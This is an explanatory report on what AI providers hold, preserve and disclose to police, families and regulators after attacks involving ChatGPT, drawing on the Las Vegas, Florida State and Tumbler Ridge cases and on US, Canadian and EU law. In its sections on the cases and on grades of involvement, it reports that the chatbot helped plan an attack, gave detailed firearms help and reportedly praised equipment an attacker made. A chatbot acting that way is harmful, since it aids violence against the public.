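# What AI providers should disclose after a violent attack involving a chatbot

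## What a provider knows after an attack, and who asks for it

The company that runs an AI chatbot, the provider, usually stores users' conversations with it. If a user later attacks people, those conversations become evidence. Police want them for their investigation, families want to know what the attacker wrote and how the chatbot replied, and governments and reporters ask whether the company noticed anything beforehand. The provider has to decide what to hand over, to whom and how soon, often before anyone else has seen the material. Other users can report a threatening post on social media, but only the company can see most chatbot activity, as the American magazine Mother Jones noted in an article on such cases.

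Few attacks of this kind are publicly known. The three described below all involved OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and the public learned of its use in a different way each time.

### Three attacks

On 1 January 2025 an active-duty American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and died by suicide. Six days later the police disclosed that he had used ChatGPT. *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (ABC News, 2025) quotes the sheriff, Kevin McMahill, as citing "clear evidence" that the tool helped the soldier plan the attack. McMahill said it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device (MPR News, 2025). OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given information already public on the internet and had warned against illegal activity.

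A gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. Prosecutors charged a suspect with two counts of first-degree murder and intend to seek the death penalty (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). OpenAI has said that it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, found an account it believed to be the suspect's and gave the information to law enforcement without being asked. The conversations became public about a year later, when WCTV, a local television station, obtained them from a state attorney's office. Florida's attorney general then opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, and in August 2026 a survivor sued the company (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

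On 10 February 2026, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia, an 18-year-old killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then herself. Ten days later, news broke that OpenAI's automated system had flagged her messages about gun violence the previous June. CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, carried that *Wall Street Journal* report and the police's confirmation that OpenAI had contacted them after the shootings. OpenAI had banned her account in the month it flagged the messages, without telling the police, and she had opened a second one. *Tumbler Ridge victims' families sue OpenAI* (Sagan, 2026) reported that the families of seven victims sued in April 2026. The provincial government sued in September, and on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of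 her ChatGPT conversations with narrow exceptions, according to *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

### Four kinds of record

The record that attracts the most attention is the chat log, which shows investigators what the attacker typed, what the chatbot replied and when, along with any attached files. The times can matter as much as the words. In the Florida case, WCTV compared the log with the police timeline and found that the last exchange came only minutes before the first shot. But all a log shows about the user is what they chose to type. It does not show whether they believed a reply or acted on it, or what else was going on in their life.

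Account data link the chat log to a person. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the data it collects, including name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history, as well as the device, internet address, approximate location and times of use. An investigator can use these to investigate whose account it was, whether the same person held others, and where and when that person used them. When OpenAI counts official demands for data, its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* classes text and files that go into or come out of the service as "content", and names, email addresses and payment details as "non-content". Account data do not show what the user discussed, and a name on an account does not prove who was typing. OpenAI was careful on this point about Florida, saying that the account was "believed to be associated with the suspect".

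An enforcement record covers what the provider did about an account: automated flags, human reviews, bans and the reasons given. It can show what the company knew and when. The best public example is a summary in a letter that O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence sixteen days after the Tumbler Ridge shootings. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police.

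That summary leaves out who the reviewers were and what they advised, which the parties now dispute. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that the review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested the allegation. The reviewers' timestamped notes from June 2025 could probably settle it, unlike a letter written after the event.

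The model record, the least familiar of the four, consists of the version of the model that produced a reply, the hidden instructions the provider had given it, and the safety settings in force at the time. Providers change all of these often, so someone who puts the attacker's question to today's chatbot is testing a different system from the one the attacker used. A *Mother Jones* reporter asked ChatGPT about firearms in March and April 2026 and received detailed help. That is evidence about the chatbot at that time, but much weaker evidence about the one in use at the time of the Florida shooting a year earlier. An investigator needs the model record to find out why the chatbot answered the attacker as it did and whether a later change has fixed the fault.

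Investigators can also easily forget to ask for the model version and hidden instructions. OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't list either as personal data, understandably, since they describe the product rather than the user. But OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) commits the company to providing only the data that a legal demand specifies. A detective who asks for everything on a user may therefore get the whole conversation without the information needed to explain it.

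Police can also look for evidence on devices. After Tumbler Ridge, they sought warrants for internet history, messages and account data on several phones and laptops, according to documents that a group of news organisations went to court to obtain (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026, *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation*). A device may hold part of a chat log, but outsiders depend on the provider for the enforcement record and the model record. If an employer pays for the account, the provider may have no enforcement record to disclose, because under most corporate plans it promises not to look at conversations except in rare circumstances. The employer's administrators may also be better placed to produce the chat log.

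### Who asks, and why

The people who ask a provider for information after an attack want different things, so a record that satisfies one may be of little use to another.

| Who asks | What they need to find out | Records that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Police | How the attacker planned the attack, whether anyone helped, whether anyone is still in danger | Account data, chat logs |
| Families and survivors | What the attacker wrote and what the chatbot replied; whether anyone could have stopped it; whether they have a legal claim | Chat logs, enforcement record |
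| Regulators | Whether the provider obeyed the law they enforce | Enforcement record, model record, internal policies |
| Courts | Whether an accused person is guilty, or a company liable | Whichever records the parties put in evidence |
| Independent investigators | How the event came about and what would prevent another | All four, the model record especially |
| The public, including reporters and legislators | Whether the product is safe, whether the company behaved well, whether the law should change | A reliable account of events, and perhaps the chat logs themselves |

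The Tumbler Ridge shootings have prompted nearly all of these requests at once. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who are investigating the shootings, have been reviewing the attacker's devices and online activity. The provincial government asked OpenAI for the chat history, and OpenAI refused, according to Weichel. The province's privacy commissioner asked for the company's policies and practices as well as its applications' interactions with the attacker. La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026) explained that the commissioner's office, which enforces the law on personal data, is concerned with whether ChatGPT used such data appropriately in its replies, including the possibility that replies influence behaviour. OpenAI did not comply, the office ordered it to in September, and the company has asked a court to review the order.

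In Florida, too, state prosecutors wanted more than the conversations. They already had chat logs when they subpoenaed OpenAI for its policies and training materials on threats to harm others, and for its policies on reporting crime. The logs could show what the gunman and the chatbot had said to each other, but not what OpenAI had instructed its staff to do about it.

Some people with a stake in the records make no requests of the provider. An attacker may have written at length about relatives, classmates or former friends, who may not know that the provider has the text until someone publishes it. They still have an interest in privacy after the attacker dies.

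### The warning and the account afterwards

Much of the anger in Canada is about whether OpenAI should have told the police about the account it banned in June 2025. A provider makes a referral when it tells police, on its own initiative, about a user it thinks may be dangerous. Whether OpenAI should have made one depends on what its staff could see at the time and on the harm a wrong decision could do, to the public if it didn't tell police or to a harmless user if it did. Michael German, a former FBI agent who has long campaigned for civil liberties, told *Mother Jones* that such monitoring "produces lots of false alarms".

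The provider's obligations after an attack are a separate matter, because nobody has to predict the violence anymore and the police usually have a suspect's name. The reasons for withholding information also change: an open investigation, a pending trial, the privacy of the people in the logs, and the danger that someone will imitate the attack.

Public debate tends to conflate whether a company should have alerted the police with whether it should release the chat logs afterwards. On 21 September 2026 British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced a lawsuit over OpenAI's failure to notify the police and, at the same news conference, complained that the company would not share the chat history. Both complaints may be justified, but resolving one does not resolve the other. O'Leary's letter conceded that, under its revised rules, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account to the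 police if it found it today. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police. The families did not learn from either statement what the chatbot had said, and in December the company was still opposing the release of the logs.

In one of the Florida lawsuits, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if the court agrees, the survivors would still have a reasonable interest in knowing what the gunman and the chatbot said to each other. After an attack, the decision not to make a referral matters chiefly as one of the facts to disclose, whether or not it was right.

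### Grades of involvement

"The attacker used ChatGPT" can describe several different situations. It may mean only that the attacker had an account. OpenAI has said it has more than 800 million users, so some attackers will have an account simply because so many people do, and an investigator can learn almost nothing from that fact alone.

In other cases the chatbot gave the attacker information that was useful for the attack. OpenAI has responded in both the Las Vegas and Florida cases that the same facts were available elsewhere. That is a serious point about causation, because a person who could have found the facts with a search engine might have carried out the same attack. But it is not decisive, because the chatbot may also have helped by selecting, combining and explaining those facts. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told *Mother Jones* that chatbots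 let vulnerable people put together in minutes a plan they could not have assembled themselves. Judging how much a chatbot helped requires its replies and some idea of what the attacker could already do.

Encouragement is more serious because it can affect the will to attack as well as the means. *Mother Jones* has since published what it reports are conversations from Tumbler Ridge, in which the chatbot praised equipment the attacker had made. The company denies that its chatbot encouraged the attack in the Florida case. A few quoted lines can make a chatbot's influence look greater or smaller than it was. Chatbots tend to reflect a user's thoughts back, so a warm reply may have strengthened an intention or merely echoed one that was already fixed. Readers need the whole exchange, in order, to have a chance of telling which happened, and even then they may not be able to.

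Finally, the provider may have flagged the user before the attack. A flag is evidence of what the company knew, but it is little evidence of what its product did. It supports a different causal claim, that a referral would have prevented the deaths. British Columbia's lawsuit makes this claim, arguing that one telephone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". The police had already dealt with the attacker. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they had confiscated guns from the house. The family later got those guns back, and they were not the ones used in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. One more report might have changed what officers did, but that is hard to know, and OpenAI's files cannot settle it.

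Showing that a chatbot caused an attack means showing that without its replies the attack would not have happened, or would have done less harm. Doctors, schools, relatives and the police hold much of the evidence for that. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in asking for the lawsuits to be moved, says much of the evidence on causation is in Canada. The company has an interest in saying so, but it is right that its own records are not enough. Its denials are weaker for the same reason. In April 2026 OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no responsibility for the Florida shooting, citing the content of the replies, but that content cannot establish that the replies made no difference to the man who read them.

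## Finding the attacker's accounts and preserving the record

Before a provider can disclose any of these records, it has to find the attacker's accounts. In the first hours it may have only a name from the news, and the attacker may have signed up under a nickname, a false name or a parent's email address. Meanwhile, the provider's systems keep deleting old data on schedule.

### From a name to an account

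A provider can start searching for the attacker's accounts when the police release a name, a reporter calls, or detectives send a request. Detectives usually bring the best information. If they have the attacker's phone, they can supply an email address or telephone number that few other people use. At a news conference, the police give a name, an age and perhaps a home town. A reporter may have a name that the police have not confirmed.

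According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI already had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. OpenAI found the account only after the police had named her, and then passed it to them. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that the public learned of the account from the letter. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) noted that two months later the public still did not know what the account contained.

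The letter does not explain how staff matched the two accounts. If only a name connected them, the earlier failure is understandable, since banning everyone who shares a name with a banned user would shut out many harmless people. If both accounts used the same phone number or device, the company had a much stronger lead from the day she opened the second one. One of the families' complaints accuses OpenAI of failing to act when she came back, Michigan Public (2026) reported, while the company says it did not know of the account until after the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The details that produced the match could help settle this dispute, so a provider should keep them along with the account.

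In a careful search, staff first list the accounts under the attacker's name and its likely variants, including accounts that the company has banned or the user has closed. They then compare those accounts with the facts the police have established. Once they have a good match, they look for other accounts with the same phone number, payment card, device or usual internet address. This way they may find accounts the attacker opened under another name.

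A provider's staff can show that two accounts probably belong to one person, but they generally need the police to identify that person. A detective can check whether the attacker's phone was signed in to the account, or whether the phone number on file is the attacker's. Until the police confirm whose account it is, the provider should word its statements as cautiously as OpenAI did in the Florida case.

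### How many people share a name

The following example shows how much a name helps in finding an attacker's accounts. The figures are invented, except that the service has 800 million users, about as many as ChatGPT.

| Detail that must match | Assumed share of the remaining users | Other people's accounts left |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | 1 in 500,000 | 1,600 |
| Country | 4 in 100 | 64 |
| Region, from the internet address | 1 in 10 | about 6 |
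| Year of birth | 1 in 40 | 0.16 |

The last figure is an average. If the provider ran this search after a hundred attacks, it would find about sixteen innocent people who matched all four details.

Suppose that exactly one account matches. It could be the attacker's, or the attacker could have no account under those details and the match could be a namesake. Let *q* be the probability that the attacker has an account with those details, and λ the average number of innocent matches, here 0.16. If innocent matches occur independently, the chance that the single match is the wrong person is:

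(1 − *q*)λ / ((1 − *q*)λ + *q*)

If *q* is one half, the result is about 14%. If *q* rises to 0.9 because the police have found the chatbot's app on the attacker's phone, the result drops below 2%. A lone match is therefore much less reliable when nobody yet knows whether the attacker used the service.

Device and payment data can narrow the list much faster. A telephone number that the police took from the attacker's phone may match only one account. But relatives share tablets, a parent's card may pay for a child's subscription, and everyone in a school may appear to use the same internet address. Each filter can also remove the right account, because some users give false birth dates or use software that disguises their location. Staff should rank the candidate accounts instead of discarding every one that fails a single filter.

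Naming the wrong person can do serious harm. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, news organisations named the gunman's brother as the killer, and people shared his Facebook page while he protested online that he was innocent. In 2024 Australia's Seven Network wrongly named a student as the man who had stabbed shoppers at Bondi Junction in Sydney. The network apologised and reached a settlement with the student. A provider that made the same mistake could also give the police a stranger's private conversations, and might stop searching while the attacker's chats came closer to deletion.

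For these reasons a provider should need much less certainty to preserve an account than to disclose it. Preserving six accounts does little harm to the five people unconnected with the attack, provided that nobody reads their chats without good reason and the company deletes the copies once it has ruled them out. Keeping their data longer than promised is a real drawback, but the company can reverse it, whereas it cannot take back a disclosure.

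### What to freeze

For each likely account, the provider should preserve:

- all conversations, with their times, including deleted chats that it still holds and earlier versions of any messages the user edited;
- uploaded files, and any images or documents the chatbot made;
- saved memory, meaning the notes that some chatbots keep about a user from one conversation to the next, and any standing instructions the user wrote;
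- account data, including logins, devices, payments and links to other accounts;
- the enforcement record, with every change of status and the reason for it;
- staff messages about the account, in email and in workplace chat;
- the model record for each reply.

Saved memory is easy to lose because it changes as the user talks to the chatbot. The notes saved on the day of the attack may differ from those that shaped a reply months earlier, so the provider also needs to preserve any earlier versions it has.

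The enforcement record needs its full history for a similar reason. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a separate lawsuit over stalking. The suit alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated a man's account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee reviewed it the next day and decided the suspension was a mistake. If that is right, a record of only the account's current status would have shown an active user and neither decision.

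Staff messages are relevant to the dispute over what OpenAI's reviewers advised, and to a newer allegation, in the lawsuits OPB covered in September 2026, that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. An entry such as "reviewed, banned, not referred" would not show whether anyone objected. Many companies set workplace chat to delete automatically, so these messages are easily lost. In 2023 James Donato, a federal judge in California, found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats for an antitrust case. Google had let employees decide for themselves whether to turn off a setting that deleted chats after 24 hours.

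### Why the provider cannot ask the model again

If a chat log is missing, typing the attacker's questions into the same model does not recover what the attacker read. A language model builds a reply one piece at a time, calculating probabilities for the possible next pieces and usually picking among them at random. If a second run had a 95% chance of making the same choice at each step of a 200-piece reply, the chance of the whole reply coming out the same would be 0.95 to the power of 200, or about one in 28,500. Real probabilities vary from piece to piece, but long replies seldom repeat exactly. Even with the random choice switched off, small rounding differences in the computers can change a word, which may then change everything after it.

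The rest of the input matters too, because the model's answer to the attacker's question also depended on the earlier conversation, any saved memory, the provider's hidden instructions and perhaps web pages it had just looked up. A separate safety filter may have blocked or altered some replies.

With a preserved model, investigators can also restore the original settings, run the same conversation a thousand times and count how often the model gives a dangerous answer. The count would show whether such replies were rare or regular, and investigators could compare it with the count for a newer version.

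Michigan Public reported that the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits specifically blame GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew that model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, three days after the attack, under a plan it had announced in January. A provider can keep a model after withdrawing it from users, but a company that retires models every few months needs to save a copy deliberately, along with the instructions and filters used at the time. Providers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so the name alone is not enough to identify it.

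### Showing that nobody has changed the copy

A provider that may be sued has an interest in what its records show, so others need a way to check that they haven't been changed. The usual method is hashing, in which a program follows fixed steps to calculate a short string of characters, called a hash, from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

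A hash can show that a file has not changed since someone calculated the hash, but not that the export was complete or that nobody edited the record beforehand. The provider should therefore calculate hashes as soon as it copies the record and give them to someone outside the company, such as the police or a court, on the same day. Sharing the hashes does not reveal the conversations, because nobody can reconstruct a long chat log from its hash.

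A custody log records what happened to the copy afterwards. An entry might read, "11 February, 14:05. Analyst 3 exported all conversations from account A, including 12 deleted chats; stored in restricted archive; hash attached." Later entries would record who opened or copied the file and why. The log should also list the searches staff ran, including those that found nothing, so an outsider can judge whether the company looked hard enough for other accounts.

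### How long providers keep deleted chats

The time for all this can be short. Under the terms it published in 2025, OpenAI removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons or had already separated them from the user's identity. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also set a 30-day limit for deleted chats, but kept chats that broke its rules for up to two years and the scores from its safety systems for up to seven. It could keep undeleted chats for up to five years if users let it train models on them. Google automatically deleted conversations with its chatbot Gemini after 18 months unless the user changed the setting. If the user had switched history off, it kept them for up to 72 hours. It kept copies that human reviewers had read for up to three years. Providers revise these terms, so an investigator needs the version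 that applied when the user wrote each chat.

If someone clears their chat history just before an attack, investigators may have about a month to obtain the chats before they are deleted, or only three days if history was switched off. A company's security exceptions may let it keep them longer, but only if it has noticed something suspicious.

A court can also override the deletion schedule. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, and the order ran until September. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account in June, while the order was in force. Chats that the attacker had deleted around that time may therefore have survived, but preservation shouldn't depend on an unrelated lawsuit.

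### The legal duty to keep evidence

American police can require a provider to preserve a user's records without first going to a judge. Under section 2703(f) of title 18 of the US Code, a provider that receives a request from a government authority must take "all necessary steps to preserve records and other evidence in its possession" while the authority seeks a court order or other legal process. The provider must keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the authority renews the request. The request alone does not let the authority see the records, and it does not cover chats that the user writes later. Orin Kerr, a law professor, has argued that copying someone's messages in this way is a seizure under the US Constitution and that the police should first need a good reason. This is a strong objection to routine requests but a weaker one after an attack, when the reason is usually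 obvious.

It is unclear whether this section applies to chatbot companies, because it belongs to the Stored Communications Act, which covers electronic communication and remote computing services. OpenAI cited the Act as a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, but in December 2026 the judge who ordered their release found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, The Canadian Press reported. The judge was not deciding what police may demand. But if later courts hold that the Act does not cover chatbots, the companies would lose a reason for withholding records, and police would lose their simplest means of preserving them. A provider can avoid the preservation problem by keeping the records voluntarily.

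Canada's equivalent expires sooner. Section 487.012 of the Criminal Code, which Parliament added in 2014, lets an officer demand that someone preserve computer data. The officer must have reasonable grounds to suspect that an offence has been or will be committed and that the data will assist the investigation. For a Canadian offence, the demand expires after 21 days, and the officer cannot make another for the same data in the same investigation. A judge or justice can then order preservation for 90 days under section 487.013. A demand made the day after the Tumbler Ridge shootings would have expired on 4 March. Such a demand may also be hard to enforce against a company in California. Canada's Bill C-34 also contains a preservation rule.

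The duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit lasts longer. American courts require a company to suspend routine deletion of relevant records once it can reasonably foresee being sued, even if nobody has asked it to. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties when a party permanently loses electronic evidence because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it. If the loss harms the other side, a judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against the company.

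The first family to sue over the Tumbler Ridge attack filed in British Columbia on 9 March 2026, less than four weeks after the attack (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI could probably foresee a lawsuit as soon as it connected the attacker's name to an account it had banned over violence. From then on, it should have kept all relevant records until the cases ended. A police request to preserve records, made on the day of the attack and renewed once, would have expired on 9 August, weeks before the province sued.

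### Telling other companies to search

An attacker may have used several chatbots, but only the company in the news has an obvious reason to look for the attacker's accounts. The nearest thing to a warning system for the others is the alert system shared by members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2017. The members set it up after a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes the three kinds of alert the system has had since a revision in 2025.

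A Perpetrator Content Incident is an alert about material that an attacker made and others are spreading, such as a live video. GIFCT's board must approve the alert, and GIFCT then informs members and relevant governments. Members can share hashes of the video so that others can find copies on their own services. After an attack in Montreal in June 2026, one of these alerts lasted about 34 hours, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026). Hash sharing is poorly suited to chatbots because a private conversation normally has no copies on other services to match.

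A Digital Footprint Incident looks more useful here. It helps companies share information when an attacker was very active online but GIFCT has found no media made as part of the attack. GIFCT also has an Incident Advisory for events about which the facts are still unclear. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists one for Tumbler Ridge dated 11 February 2026, the day after the shootings.

According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), seven companies joined in 2025, including Anthropic but not OpenAI, and five of the 39 members at the end of that year offered AI services. GIFCT had 44 members by November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). But O'Leary's letter about the second Tumbler Ridge account does not mention an alert from other companies.

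The alerts also have limits that adding members would not fix. They cover terrorist and violent extremist events, so a shooting at home or at work with no ideological motive may not trigger an alert. And an alert that an attack has happened does not give a provider the email address or phone number it needs to find the attacker's account.

Companies could share those details directly. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual abuse, already runs Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange signals such as email addresses linked to abusive accounts. A similar programme for attacks would find more accounts, but it would also spread a mistaken identification to every member within hours. Hashing the addresses would give only limited protection, because a company could hash all its own users' addresses and see which matched. If companies share identifiers,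 they should wait until the police have confirmed them, and use them only to freeze accounts until each provider has checked its own match.

A provider can decide in advance to search its accounts whenever police name the attacker in a mass killing, even if no one has mentioned its chatbot.

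## Giving records to the police

Once a provider has frozen an attacker's accounts, it has to decide what it may give the police before they have a warrant. A federal statute may bar an American company from handing over chat logs at that stage. Police in another country may have to wait months for the same logs.

### What the Stored Communications Act allows

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect email and other messages that companies hold for their customers. Whether it covers ChatGPT is in dispute, but a careful provider has to plan as if it does.

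Section 2702 bars a company that serves the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of a customer's messages to anyone unless an exception applies. American law defines contents as "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so an employee who summarises a chat log to a detective over the phone has disclosed contents, even if they send none of the log itself.

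The most important exception after an attack is section 2702(b)(8), which allows emergency disclosure to a "governmental entity". The provider must believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury, and that the danger requires disclosure without delay. It may then disclose only communications that relate to the emergency. FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2702* shows that the Justice Department, but not local police, must report how many accounts it received such disclosures from and summarise the reasons for disclosure in cases it closed without charges.

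Another exception lets a provider give a law enforcement agency messages that it came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A confession that a reviewer finds while checking for spam might qualify. Messages that staff find by searching for a named killer's account are hard to call inadvertent discoveries.

The Act's rules for account data are looser. A provider may give the data to anyone except a governmental entity, which the Act defines as an American federal, state or local body. To give them to American police, it needs legal process, the user's consent, an emergency or one of a few narrower grounds. Read literally, the Act would bar OpenAI from volunteering an attacker's login times to the FBI without one of those grounds, but would let it give them to the Canadian police or a newspaper. Other privacy laws and the company's own promises might still prevent that.

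The Act protects customers' data, so it does not restrict disclosure of the model record. An enforcement record contains both account data, such as the date of a ban, and message contents, such as a message quoted in a reviewer's note.

The Act has no general exception for civil lawsuits. In 2006 a California appeals court refused to let Apple use a civil subpoena to get emails from a website's email provider. People who sue normally have to get messages from whoever wrote or received them, which is difficult when the writer is dead. OpenAI has a separate procedure for civil demands, which a California court must have issued or adopted.

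### When the attacker is dead or in custody

In the first hours after an attack, the emergency exception can apply even if the attacker is dead. The soldier in Las Vegas had killed himself, but a man had driven a truck into a crowd in New Orleans earlier the same day, and investigators were trying to find out whether the two attacks were linked. The attacks turned out to be unconnected, but at the time a provider could honestly have believed that the soldier's chats might reveal an accomplice, another target or a second device, and that someone might die while the police waited for a warrant.

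The case for using the exception weakens as the police rule these dangers out. Once they have searched the attacker's home and vehicle and found no sign of anyone else, the chat log is evidence of a past crime. The statute requires a danger to life, so the families' need for answers, however urgent, does not satisfy it.

The risk that someone may imitate the attack is real, but it should not be enough to trigger the exception. That risk follows every well-publicised attack for months, and the police rarely need a dead attacker's messages within the hour to deal with it. If it were enough, the exception would apply so often that the ban would have little effect. A more specific threat arose after Tumbler Ridge. Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) reports that the RCMP investigated online threats that had forced the cancellation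 of a victim's funeral. Even then, the attacker's messages would qualify only if they bore on those threats, for example by identifying who was making them.

The police cannot tell whether a log mentions an accomplice, and the provider has to read it to find out. Trained staff should read the most recent conversations first, looking for other people, places and devices. If they find any, they should send those passages at once. The Act requires an honest belief, so a provider that turns out to be wrong has a good defence. If the staff find nothing, the argument for sending the rest without a warrant is weak.

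The case for giving records to the police without a warrant is even weaker when a suspect is alive and facing trial, as in Florida, because defence lawyers may challenge evidence obtained that way. The police can also usually get a warrant easily after an attack.

### Subpoenas and warrants

American police can use three kinds of legal demand, and each gives access to more than the last. A subpoena, which prosecutors can often issue without going to a judge, covers basic account data such as name, address, login times and means of payment. Police need a court order to get other account records, and must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant and material to the investigation. To get the chat log, they need a warrant, which a judge grants if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the messages contain evidence of a crime.

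U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lets police obtain the contents of messages stored for 180 days or less "only pursuant to a warrant", but it is less strict about older messages. The messages that OpenAI flagged in June 2025 were more than 180 days old by the day of the Tumbler Ridge attack. However, a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email of any age, and OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for all user content.

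The table compares the routes. The speeds are rough because they depend on the judge, the company and how well the police drafted the demand.

| Route | Legal test in the United States | Data it can reach | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own approach | An exception in the Act, usually an emergency | Whatever relates to the emergency | Minutes, if staff know whom to call |
| Emergency request from police | The same good-faith belief in a danger to life | The same | Hours |
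| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation | Basic account data | Days to weeks |
| Court order | Specific facts showing relevance | Most other account records | Days to weeks |
| Warrant | Probable cause | Everything it names, including chat logs | Hours for the judge, then days or weeks for the company |
| Treaty request from abroad | A foreign government's request, then an American warrant for contents | Whatever the warrant names | Months |

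### Police in another country

American police can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the server is abroad, but foreign police have a harder time getting it. The emergency exception covers disclosure to a "governmental entity", which means an American one, so a literal reading would let OpenAI send chat logs to the FBI but not directly to the RCMP. The simplest solution is for OpenAI to give the logs to the FBI, which can pass them on. The exception for inadvertent discoveries refers to "a law enforcement agency", which may include foreign police, but it has the weakness described above.

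When there is no emergency, police traditionally request records through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which governments gather evidence for each other. Canadian police take their request to the Justice Department in Ottawa, which sends it to its counterpart in Washington. Lawyers there check it and ask an American judge for a warrant. The company then hands over the records, which travel back the same way. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average.

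Congress created a faster route in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. In the Act's findings, printed in U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018), Congress acknowledged that one country may order a company to produce data that another forbids it to disclose. The Act allows agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have agreements in force. Canada began negotiating one in 2022 but had none in force by the end of 2025.

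Canadian law would have been less of an obstacle after Tumbler Ridge. The federal privacy statute, PIPEDA, lets a company give information to the police on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime, including one already committed. The company does not have to show an emergency, which a separate exception covers. Under section 487.014 of the Criminal Code, a judge can also order a company to produce data that will provide evidence of an offence. In 2018 British Columbia's Court of Appeal held that such an order could name Craigslist, an American company with only a virtual presence in the province, though whether the order could be enforced in California is a separate question.

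European law is more demanding in places. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life has taken place or is likely to. Since August 2026 the e-Evidence Regulation has also let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve an order for contents. It is unclear whether either law covers chatbot companies. The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, protects living people whom an attacker wrote about, but not the dead.

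### Tumbler Ridge, 10 to 12 February 2026

On 23 February British Columbia's premier, David Eby, gave reporters a timeline of his government's contacts with OpenAI, which the radio station CJME carried. Eby said the province's minister of state for artificial intelligence, Rick Glumac, met the company to discuss regulation at about 1:30 p.m. on 10 February, the day of the attack, shortly before the police announced an active shooter. On 11 February the premier's principal secretary, Meghan Sali, met the company's representatives a couple of hours after the police had named the attacker. On 12 February OpenAI asked Sali how to contact the RCMP.

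"The time frame is what makes me angry," Eby said.

The province had already said in a statement that the parties had arranged the 11 February meeting weeks earlier to discuss a possible office in Canada. It also said that its director of policing had put OpenAI in touch with the RCMP after the request on 12 February, and that the company had not told anyone in government that it might have evidence.

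The police confirmed much less. In The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026), Staff Sergeant Kris Clark said that OpenAI had contacted investigators after the shootings, but he gave no date. He also called a headline saying staff had "raised alarms" months earlier "somewhat misleading", because the company had raised them only internally.

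OpenAI confirmed that it had approached the police after the attack, and O'Leary's letter added that it had shared the second account "upon its discovery". Neither statement gave a date, so the dates of the meetings and of the request for a contact come from the province. "Shared" could mean that OpenAI gave the police an email address or the entire chat log. None of the three statements shows when the RCMP first received any records, or what they received.

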